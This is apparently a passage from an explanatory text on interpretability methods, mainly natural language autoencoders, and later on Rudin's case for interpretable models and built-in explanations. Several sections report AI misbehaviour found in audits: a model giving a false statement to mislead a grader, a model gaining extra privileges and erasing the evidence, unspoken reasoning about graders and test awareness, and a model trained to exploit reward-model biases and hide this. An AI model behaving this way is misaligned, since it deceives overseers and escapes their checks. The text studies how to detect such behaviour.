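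Starting with untrained copies works poorly because the verbalizer has never received a deep activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In early experiments, some training runs from this starting point produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summary from the target model's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

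The warm start has much the same weakness as training on radiologists' sentences. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summary is an educated guess about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of Claude's summaries persists through the rest of the training. But the next stage rewards something that depends on the target model itself. It minimises the squared error between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

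loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so it can learn from this loss by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, much as the bird explainer by Hendricks and colleagues did. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing helps keep the text readable.

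Here is one round trip. A text about a purge at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off in the middle of a title: "the Annals of the Jos". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that this one is just (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer writes three descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each back into an activation:

| Invented description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Reward |
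|---|---|---|---|
| Korean royal chronicle, title breaks off after "Jos" | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Formal account of a historical event | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 | −0.80 |

The average reward is about −0.43. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first description, which scored well above average, and less likely to write the third. The probability of the second hardly changes. The reconstructor learns to bring its output for each of these descriptions closer to (0.6, 0.8). Training the two together could eventually spoil the method, because they might develop a private code in which a sentence about recipes stands for Korean history. False details can also remain if they don't hurt the reconstruction, and NLA descriptions do contain invented details, such as quotations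 that were never in the text.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) turns the error into a score:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.4, an average error of 0.26 gives an FVE of 0.35, and an error of 0.08 gives 0.8. For the real NLAs, the warm start typically produced an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

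Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions also became more informative, using five tests where they could predict what an activation would encode. Scores rose with training for all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start.

They also fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions, as Activation Oracles do. If NLA training teaches a general ability to read activations, it should be good preparation for this task. The resulting oracles beat those with no preparation, but further NLA training after the warm start didn't always help. Learning to reproduce the preceding text from an activation, which is simpler and needs less compute, often gave similar results. Simple changes to a question's wording also shifted scores by about ten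 percentage points in either direction.

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed only 90 hours on the newer H200 to train an oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing the activations at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic and the interpretability website Neuronpedia have released a public demo where people without this computing power can try trained NLAs for Gemma and Llama.

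### Editing a description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test some descriptions by changing them and checking whether the target model's behaviour changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before Opus had written any of the second line. Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found the same kind of planning using other methods.

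They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations. Subtracting the original version from the edited one gave a direction, Δ, which they added to Claude's real activation *h* at the line break:

new activation = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 or above, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The reported success rate was roughly 50%, because many of the other completions were odd or incoherent. Completely replacing Claude's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where planning was known to occur.

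This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that influence the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. Adding a strong "mouse" direction might make Claude write about mice whatever it had planned. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that gave a reward for even numbers. Claude nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction.

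The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the preferred answer, so it can't have worked simply by promoting a word that Claude then repeated. It therefore gives better evidence than the rhyme does that the description captured something behind the choice. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the preference through Anthropic's public interface.

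### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

The most convincing case involved an unplanned fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

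The researchers examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions named the right language well before Claude used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed to be treating the user as a speaker of that language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, so that Claude had learned to guess which language lay behind an English prompt. They searched the training data and found such examples.

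Five conversations are a small sample, but the researchers could check the training data without relying on the NLA. The descriptions had led them to a specific prediction that turned out to be true, though the faulty data doesn't prove that every sentence about Claude's state was accurate.

The unreported calculator error is less clear. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this by showing that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone, but the graph can't settle what Claude intended.

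### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail. In the test, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

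To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts and generated a description for each token. A language model labeled whether each description referred to a test, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

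Anthropic applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The measured rate of test awareness was above 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten, Claude never expressed suspicion in words. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

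The comparison with real use matters because a rule based on 50 descriptions can often be wrong even if each description rarely is. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would flag 22% of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations shows that such errors are rarer than this on ordinary text. But benchmark questions look different from ordinary requests, and the verbalizer, as a copy of Claude, might itself recognise their format.

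Two further experiments address this concern. In one, Claude rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the other, the researchers steered Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they steered towards the direction and fell when they steered away from it.

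The rise is weak evidence, because the verbalizer may only have described what the researchers had added. The fall is more informative because the test questions were the same, so the descriptions must have depended on something in Claude's activations and not only on the wording of the questions.

In the blackmail test, by contrast, Claude expressed suspicion in words more often than the NLA detected it. The sample covered only fifty tokens of a response that runs to thousands, so it could easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

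Asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute than using an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that Claude might work this out only when asked, or might not answer honestly. Both are reasonable arguments for NLAs, but neither is a result from comparing the two methods.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to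 conceal this.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them, not just notice that the model added chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models.

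The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models.

It is also unclear whether the crucial information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. The NLA's training data contained nothing about the Oxford study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the documents. The verbalizer may have recognised the chocolate as one of the biases from that earlier training, without finding the idea in the activation. Either way, the explanation helps an auditor find out what the model has learned, but if the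 information came from the weights, it doesn't show what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

NLAs also gave no further benefit when auditors could search the pretraining documents. That search alone often led them to the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they discovered.

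### Later audits and improved versions

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its checks of new models. In one case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone reading the transcripts could see the false declaration and the removal of evidence, but the motives that the NLA added are much harder to verify.

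Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs during Claude Opus 4.8's training and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. According to the newsletter *41 days*, Anthropic reported such unspoken reasoning in about 5% of training episodes in the model's system card and called the tendency "concerning".

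Bazzani and Mossing's own experiments test the makers' central claim more directly. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, or the native language of a person writing in English. Qwen answered from either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of the activations it produced while reading the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for each question. Since the descriptions came only from Qwen's activations, those activations must have encoded information that was missing from its answers based on the text. The gap may be smaller for stronger models, since Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for an NLA to add.

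This still doesn't show that Qwen uses the information, and another of their tests gave a less favourable result. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen then answered wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. The NLA's task was to reveal this from an activation. Its performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, even an excellent verbalizer couldn't tell people whether the model would have answered differently without a particular cue, which is one of the things they most want to learn from an explanation.

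Their changes improved most of the other results. An ordinary NLA reads one layer, but for six Taboo models the secret word was easier to recover from an earlier layer. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. A short final stage of training also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones.

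One way to cover long transcripts with less computation is to describe the average of many activations at once. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. When Qwen invented a result because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, so averaging made them easier to detect as long as the average stayed within that passage. The secret word in a Taboo game showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging made it harder to detect.

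All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of training, but some fell over the next 400, even as the reconstructions kept improving. By the end, the descriptions were less useful for identifying a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They think the verbalizer had replaced some of this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

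### Describing the difference between two models

Developers often want to know what fine-tuning has changed in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and used an NLA to describe the result. NLAs are trained on whole activations, so it wasn't obvious that they could interpret the difference between two.

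The researchers first tested whether the descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, if they subtract the activation for "Athens" from the one for "Greece" and add the one for "Baghdad", the description should mention Iraq. Across four open models and about 30,000 such combinations, 80–87% of descriptions named the target word when the researchers used activations from the words' own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. A description of "Baghdad" alone could also mention Iraq, but the rate was still 77–82% when the researchers kept only the cases in which the added word's own description didn't name the target.

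An NLA trained on one model also worked for most lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so those versions did not need NLAs of their own. Reconstructions got noticeably worse for versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the four models, and failed for a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then tested Taboo models, with 20 secret words for each of the four original models. The NLAs recovered most of the words from ordinary prompts unrelated to the game. The best places to look were tokens before the user's message, such as the markers that set up the conversation, so an auditor could find the secret before the model has written anything. But the descriptions mentioned "book" for every Taboo model, whatever its secret word, and mentioned "song" too often. An auditor who didn't compare several models could mistake a word the NLA tends to produce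 anyway for the model's secret.

NLAs did less well at identifying models that had learned to give harmful advice. An agent read each method's output and wrote a hypothesis about what had changed, and the hypothesis was graded from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. The agent in the last column had no interpretability tool but could send the models up to five prompts.

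| What the model learned | ADL | Activation Oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three interpretability methods beat prompting. ADL had the highest average and doesn't need a trained verbalizer. The order of the other two is uncertain because there were only three models, and the oracle was best on finance but worse than the NLA on medicine. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute part of the NLA's weakness to its writing style. Its descriptions usually began with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial advice only in passing, so the agent took the format to be the main finding.

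They also gave two NLAs further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven Taboo models that the training hadn't used. Descriptions of one model rarely named another model's secret word, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still found none of the words that it had never found before.

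## The case for models that explain themselves

Researchers who train an explainer for a finished model have to check it against a computation that nobody designed to be explained, and their checks are often inconclusive. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should avoid this problem by using an interpretable model wherever a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. What counts as interpretable depends on the field, but typical examples are a short list of rules and a scoring system whose points a doctor can add up by hand.

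### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of the original model's behavior. If the two agreed on everything, people could use the explanation instead of the original. So if they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

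This argument is weaker than it seems, because users can often find the 10% of cases where the two models disagree by running both on the same case and comparing the outputs. The argument also applies only to explanations that replace the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "painting over the marker lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1", can be entirely true without replacing the classifier.

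Rudin's second and stronger point is that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, and comparing outputs won't reveal this. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. If so, a rule that uses race could predict the scores well and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

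She also offers a replacement. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest if none of its three rules applies. On data from Broward County in Florida, its rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A defendant can check the three rules in a minute. If 1% of entries were mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 factors would contain at least one mistake.

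Rudin expects models that explain themselves to exist in many fields. On a typical dataset, many models predict about equally well, and the larger this set, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data than from the choice of algorithm. But data from the grid and the courts come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age. For images, Rudin concedes that interpretability has no clear definition.

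One of her medical examples slightly supports post hoc methods. Citing the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, she writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the network's shortcut. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still give developers something to test. It is much less suitable for justifying a decision to a patient or a defendant, who usually can't test it.

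### What a heat map leaves open

A heat map can highlight the right part of an image and still give the user very little information. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so the highlighted region can't explain why the model would label the picture a husky rather than a flute. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. A classifier that was always wrong could have equally convincing maps.

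Here is an invented case. A classifier diagnoses pneumonia, and the heat map highlights one small square over the lower right lung. Hiding the square removes the diagnosis, so the location is right. At least four reasons are still possible:

| What the classifier may have responded to | Change to the X-ray that would test it |
|---|---|
| The white haze of fluid in the lung | Darken the haze and leave the rest alone |
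| The blurred edge of the diaphragm | Redraw the edge sharply |
| A wire from a monitor, which sicker patients are more likely to wear | Erase the wire and keep the haze |
| The grain of a portable scanner, which staff use for patients who can't stand | Replace the grain with that of a fixed scanner |

The first two are medical reasons and the last two are shortcuts that could fail at another hospital, but the map looks the same in all four cases. A finer map might separate the wire from the haze, because the wire covers only a thin line, but it couldn't separate out the grain, which occupies the same pixels as the haze.

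Rudin's preferred approach for images, the prototype network, partly answers this objection. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. The user sees the matching pairs whose similarities determine the prediction. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But the network learns its measure of similarity, so users still can't see whether two heads match because of their colour or their shape.

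### Attention maps that affect the decision

Other designs build a heat map into the classifier. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, divided a classifier into two halves and added a branch between them. The branch produces one map per class, merges them into a single map *M* with values from 0 to 1, and uses it to strengthen the features *g* from the first half:

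new features = (1 + *M*) × *g*

The second half then classifies the picture from the new features. Training minimizes the sum of two classification errors, one for the branch and one for the second half.

The map affects the decision only weakly. A cell with a value of 0 keeps its features at full strength, and a cell with a value of 1 doubles them, so the classifier can still rely heavily on a region that the map leaves dark. Fukui and colleagues also tried multiplying the features by the map alone (*M* × *g*), which removes the dark regions, but this was slightly less accurate on four of the five networks they tested. Because the branch merges all the classes into one map, the map also can't show what separates a husky from a flute.

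Bounded logit attention is stricter. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, start from a classifier that averages the feature vectors *fᵢ* of 49 cells and predicts from the average. Their module gives each cell a score *u* · *fᵢ*, where *u* is a list of learned weights, and replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

*ℓᵢ* = min(*u* · *fᵢ*, 0)

*qᵢ* = exp(θ*ℓᵢ*) / Σ exp(θ*ℓⱼ*)

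average = Σ *qᵢfᵢ*

Suppose four cells score 2, 0.5, −10 and −30, and θ is 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments. The minimum turns the first two scores into 0, so those cells tie with weights of about 0.41 each, while the other two get 0.15 and 0.02. After training, the module averages the tied cells equally and discards the rest. The number of cells it keeps can vary from picture to picture, which suits objects of different sizes. However, Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge that the map shows only where the features are.

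Sun and Liò (2025), in *Multi-Head Explainer*, insert gates that strengthen some features, along with extra classifiers that train the earlier layers. This table gives the reported accuracy of all three designs, in per cent:

| Design and task | Ordinary model | With built-in explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention branch, ImageNet | 77.81 | 78.63 |
| Attention branch, small pictures in 100 classes | 75.86 | 77.18 |
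| Bounded logit attention, cats and dogs | 99.12 | 99.02 |
| Bounded logit attention, 120 dog breeds | 83.57 | 82.34 |
| Multi-Head Explainer, ImageNet | 69.75 | 70.57 |
| Multi-Head Explainer, tissue samples | 68.10 | 66.81 |
| Multi-Head Explainer, news topics | 94.56 | 93.63 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, which supports Rudin's view that explanation doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. The gains may not be due to the maps, since the attention branch and the Multi-Head Explainer also add layers and training signals. Baumhauer and colleagues report a larger gain on ImageNet, from 46.9% to 52.5%, for a version that ignores low-weighted cells during training. But they trained each model only once, for two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence.

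### Predictions that are sums of scores

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, connect the explanation to the output more directly. Their network, ViaSHAP, produces a score φᵢ for each input feature and class, and the prediction is the total:

prediction = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_*d*

A function such as softmax can then turn the totals into probabilities.

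Adding up the scores isn't enough to make them meaningful. If two regions of a picture together raise the output by 0.8, the network could credit them with 0.8 and 0, or with 0.4 each, and make the same prediction. The loss therefore has a second term that pushes the scores towards Shapley values:

loss = prediction error + β × [*f*(S) − *f*(none) − sum of the scores in S]²

*f*(S) is the network's output when given only the features in the set S, *f*(none) is its output when given none of them, and β sets the importance of the term. This is essentially FastSHAP's loss, except that one network is both the explainer and the model being explained.

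On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP was about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, two strong standard methods, and significantly more accurate than the same network trained without the Shapley term. The best version used a newer type of network that learns a function for each connection, and versions built from ordinary layers did worse. Alkhatib and colleagues also trained ViaSHAP on small photographs but did not compare it with an ordinary network, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, it loses on images.

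ViaSHAP's explanations were more accurate than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same ViaSHAP model. On tabular data, they were closer to reference Shapley values. On photographs, hiding the top half of the features in ViaSHAP's ranking lowered the score of its ResNet-18 version to 0.611, while hiding the top half in FastSHAP's ranking lowered it to 0.755. Keeping only the top half gave a score of 0.990 with ViaSHAP's ranking and 0.954 with FastSHAP's.

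Part of this advantage may come from changes to the model itself. FastSHAP explains a frozen backbone, but ViaSHAP can also reduce the loss by learning to respond to features more simply. The proof that perfect training gives exact Shapley values assumes that the second term can reach zero, which happens only if the effects of the features are additive. Simplifying the model is one of the main attractions of joint training, and it isn't a fault if the predictions stay accurate.

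The scores always add up to the prediction, but they can be poor estimates of the Shapley values. With the default settings, their cosine similarity to the reference values (where 1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.466 to 0.971 across the 25 datasets. Without the function that turns totals into probabilities, the lowest similarity rose to 0.683.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that many built-in explanations are only "parallel rationalizations", because the model produces them alongside its prediction. In their own design, called PiNets, the explanation comes immediately before the output, and simple arithmetic connects the two:

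output = *a* + Σ πᵢ(*x*) × *zᵢ*

Each *zᵢ* is a feature the reader can see, such as the brightness of a pixel, and *a* is a constant. A deep network calculates the coefficient πᵢ(*x*) separately for each input *x*. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the sum. Anyone can check the addition, but the equation doesn't show why the pixel received that coefficient.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on whether a drawing contained a triangle. One version had an unsuitable decoder, the part that arranges the coefficients into a picture, or map. This version classified the drawings accurately, but its maps looked random. They satisfied the equation exactly, but the network had apparently made its decision earlier and was passing the answer through arbitrary pixels, a case of encoding. A better decoder produced maps that showed where the triangles were, and showing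 the network just 25 correct maps during training made its own maps nearly perfect. So a guarantee about the last step of a calculation isn't enough to make an explanation useful.

The triangle test could not have shown a large loss of accuracy, because the researchers kept only models that reached at least 98% on validation data. In a more realistic test, a PiNet learned to estimate the area of water in satellite pictures from the correct totals alone. Its map had an overlap score of 0.256 with the true water, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on labels for every pixel. The PiNet did better on the total area, with an average error of 1,110 pixels compared with 2,582, but only the PiNet had trained on the totals. This PiNet added up the coefficients and left out the visible features, so the experiment did not test the full equation.

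### Whether attention is an explanation

A built-in map can affect every prediction and still mislead people about the reasons for it. Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with text classifiers that use attention. A recurrent network turns each word of a review into a vector *hₜ*, attention gives the word a weight αₜ, and the model classifies the weighted sum Σ αₜ*hₜ*. The weights may not show how important each word was to the prediction, though they are easy to read that way.

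Jain and Wallace (2019) give the example of a negative film review in *Attention is not Explanation*. The model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. When Jain and Wallace shifted the attention to other words, mainly "was", and changed nothing else, the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the attention weights at random changed it by a median of only 0.006. If the model gives the same answer when its attention is on different words, highlighting "waste" as the word responsible is misleading.

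This is probably possible because a recurrent network mixes information between words. The vector at "was" can also encode that the film was a waste of time, so it makes little difference which of the two vectors gets the weight. Another result from Jain and Wallace fits this explanation. For film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37 in the recurrent network, but about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately.

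Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, no trained model had produced the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model and, separately for each review, shuffled them or run an automated search for alternatives. Second, a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the original.

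Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. When every word got equal weight, the score for sorting news articles barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, but the score for identifying diabetes from hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Attention can't explain much on a task where it makes little difference, so they dropped the news datasets.

Another test used attention weights from different sources in a simpler network that could not mix information between words. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a rival model trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. The original weights also clearly beat the rival's on two of the other three datasets, but not on anaemia classification, where the scores were 0.931 and 0.932.

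These results show that the original weights aren't arbitrary, because they usually mark words useful for the task. But a user wants to know whether the original model relied on those words, and the results don't show that it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found Jain and Wallace's evidence of weak correlations convincing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to explain models when other methods exist specifically to score the importance of inputs. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) doubts that researchers will settle the debate soon.

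Attention maps for images have the same problem, because they weight features from deep layers, and each feature can draw on a large part of the picture. Bounded logit attention removes the cells it doesn't select, but a selected cell over the lung may already contain information about a metal marker in the corner.

### Where an interpretable model may not be available

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data, and it may not carry over to raw images or language. Her argument from the Rashomon set depends on many different models doing well on the same task. If only very large networks can do the task, there may be no simple model among them. Enouen and Liu's additive model for recognising birds, for example, was only about half as accurate as an ordinary network. Prototype networks do much better, but they are much harder to understand than three rules about age and prior offences.

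Language is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model could present its output as a weighted sum over words, but a large network would have to calculate the weights, and most of what people want explained would happen inside that network. Lobet and Chiaromonte leave text to future work.

Many people also need explanations of models they can't replace. A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it. The developer of a frontier language model could, but retraining would take a great deal of computation and produce a different model that needs new safety tests. And a new model can't explain decisions the old one already made.

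Bounded logit attention partly avoids this problem, because developers can freeze the whole classifier and train only the added module. On three datasets, this was on average about as accurate as training the final classification layer along with the module. But if predictions pass through the module, the system makes decisions differently even though the old weights haven't changed, whereas if the original classifier makes the predictions, the map is an ordinary post hoc explanation. Baumhauer and colleagues checked how well such maps might fit the original classifier by comparing them with scores from LIME, which estimates how important parts of a picture are from the classifier's responses to many partly hidden copies of it. The correlations were only moderate, between 0.37 and 0.47.

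Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that interpretable models are always as accurate as black boxes, and it would show the difference in each case. It would also make organisations try interpretable methods. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never attempt to build an interpretable model, so they can't know whether they needed a black box.

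## Whether the highlighted features hide the answer

A model could guarantee that its highlighted features matter by making its prediction from those features alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model like this for beer reviews. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a review, and another, the predictor, predicts the reviewer's ratings from those words. The two networks learn together. Their loss penalizes each selected word and each switch between selected and unselected words, so the selections tend to be short phrases.

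The selector is trained without examples of the words a person would choose, but its selections looked sensible. In about 1,000 beer reviews, people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based model.

Two later systems trained a selector and a predictor in the same way. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which picks a fixed number of features and can explain a model that is already trained. Its predictor has to recover that model's output instead of the true label. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number of features vary between inputs.

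In all three systems, the predictor can learn from which features the selector picked, as well as from what those features contain. The selector's choice can then reveal the answer even if the features themselves are irrelevant, a failure called encoding.

### How a blank corner can reveal the class

Suppose that half of a set of pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the corners of every picture are plain white. The selector may show the predictor only one small square. Training could go like this:

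1. At first the selector chooses squares almost at random, but it happens to choose the top left corner slightly more often for cats and the top right corner slightly more often for dogs.
2. The predictor learns to answer "cat" a little more often when it receives the left corner.
3. This makes the left corner a better choice for cats, so training pushes the selector to choose it more often.
4. Eventually the selector shows the left corner for every cat and the right corner for every dog, and the predictor is right 100% of the time.

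The selector receives the whole picture, so it does all the classifying. To explain a cat picture, it highlights a white square that looks the same in every dog picture.

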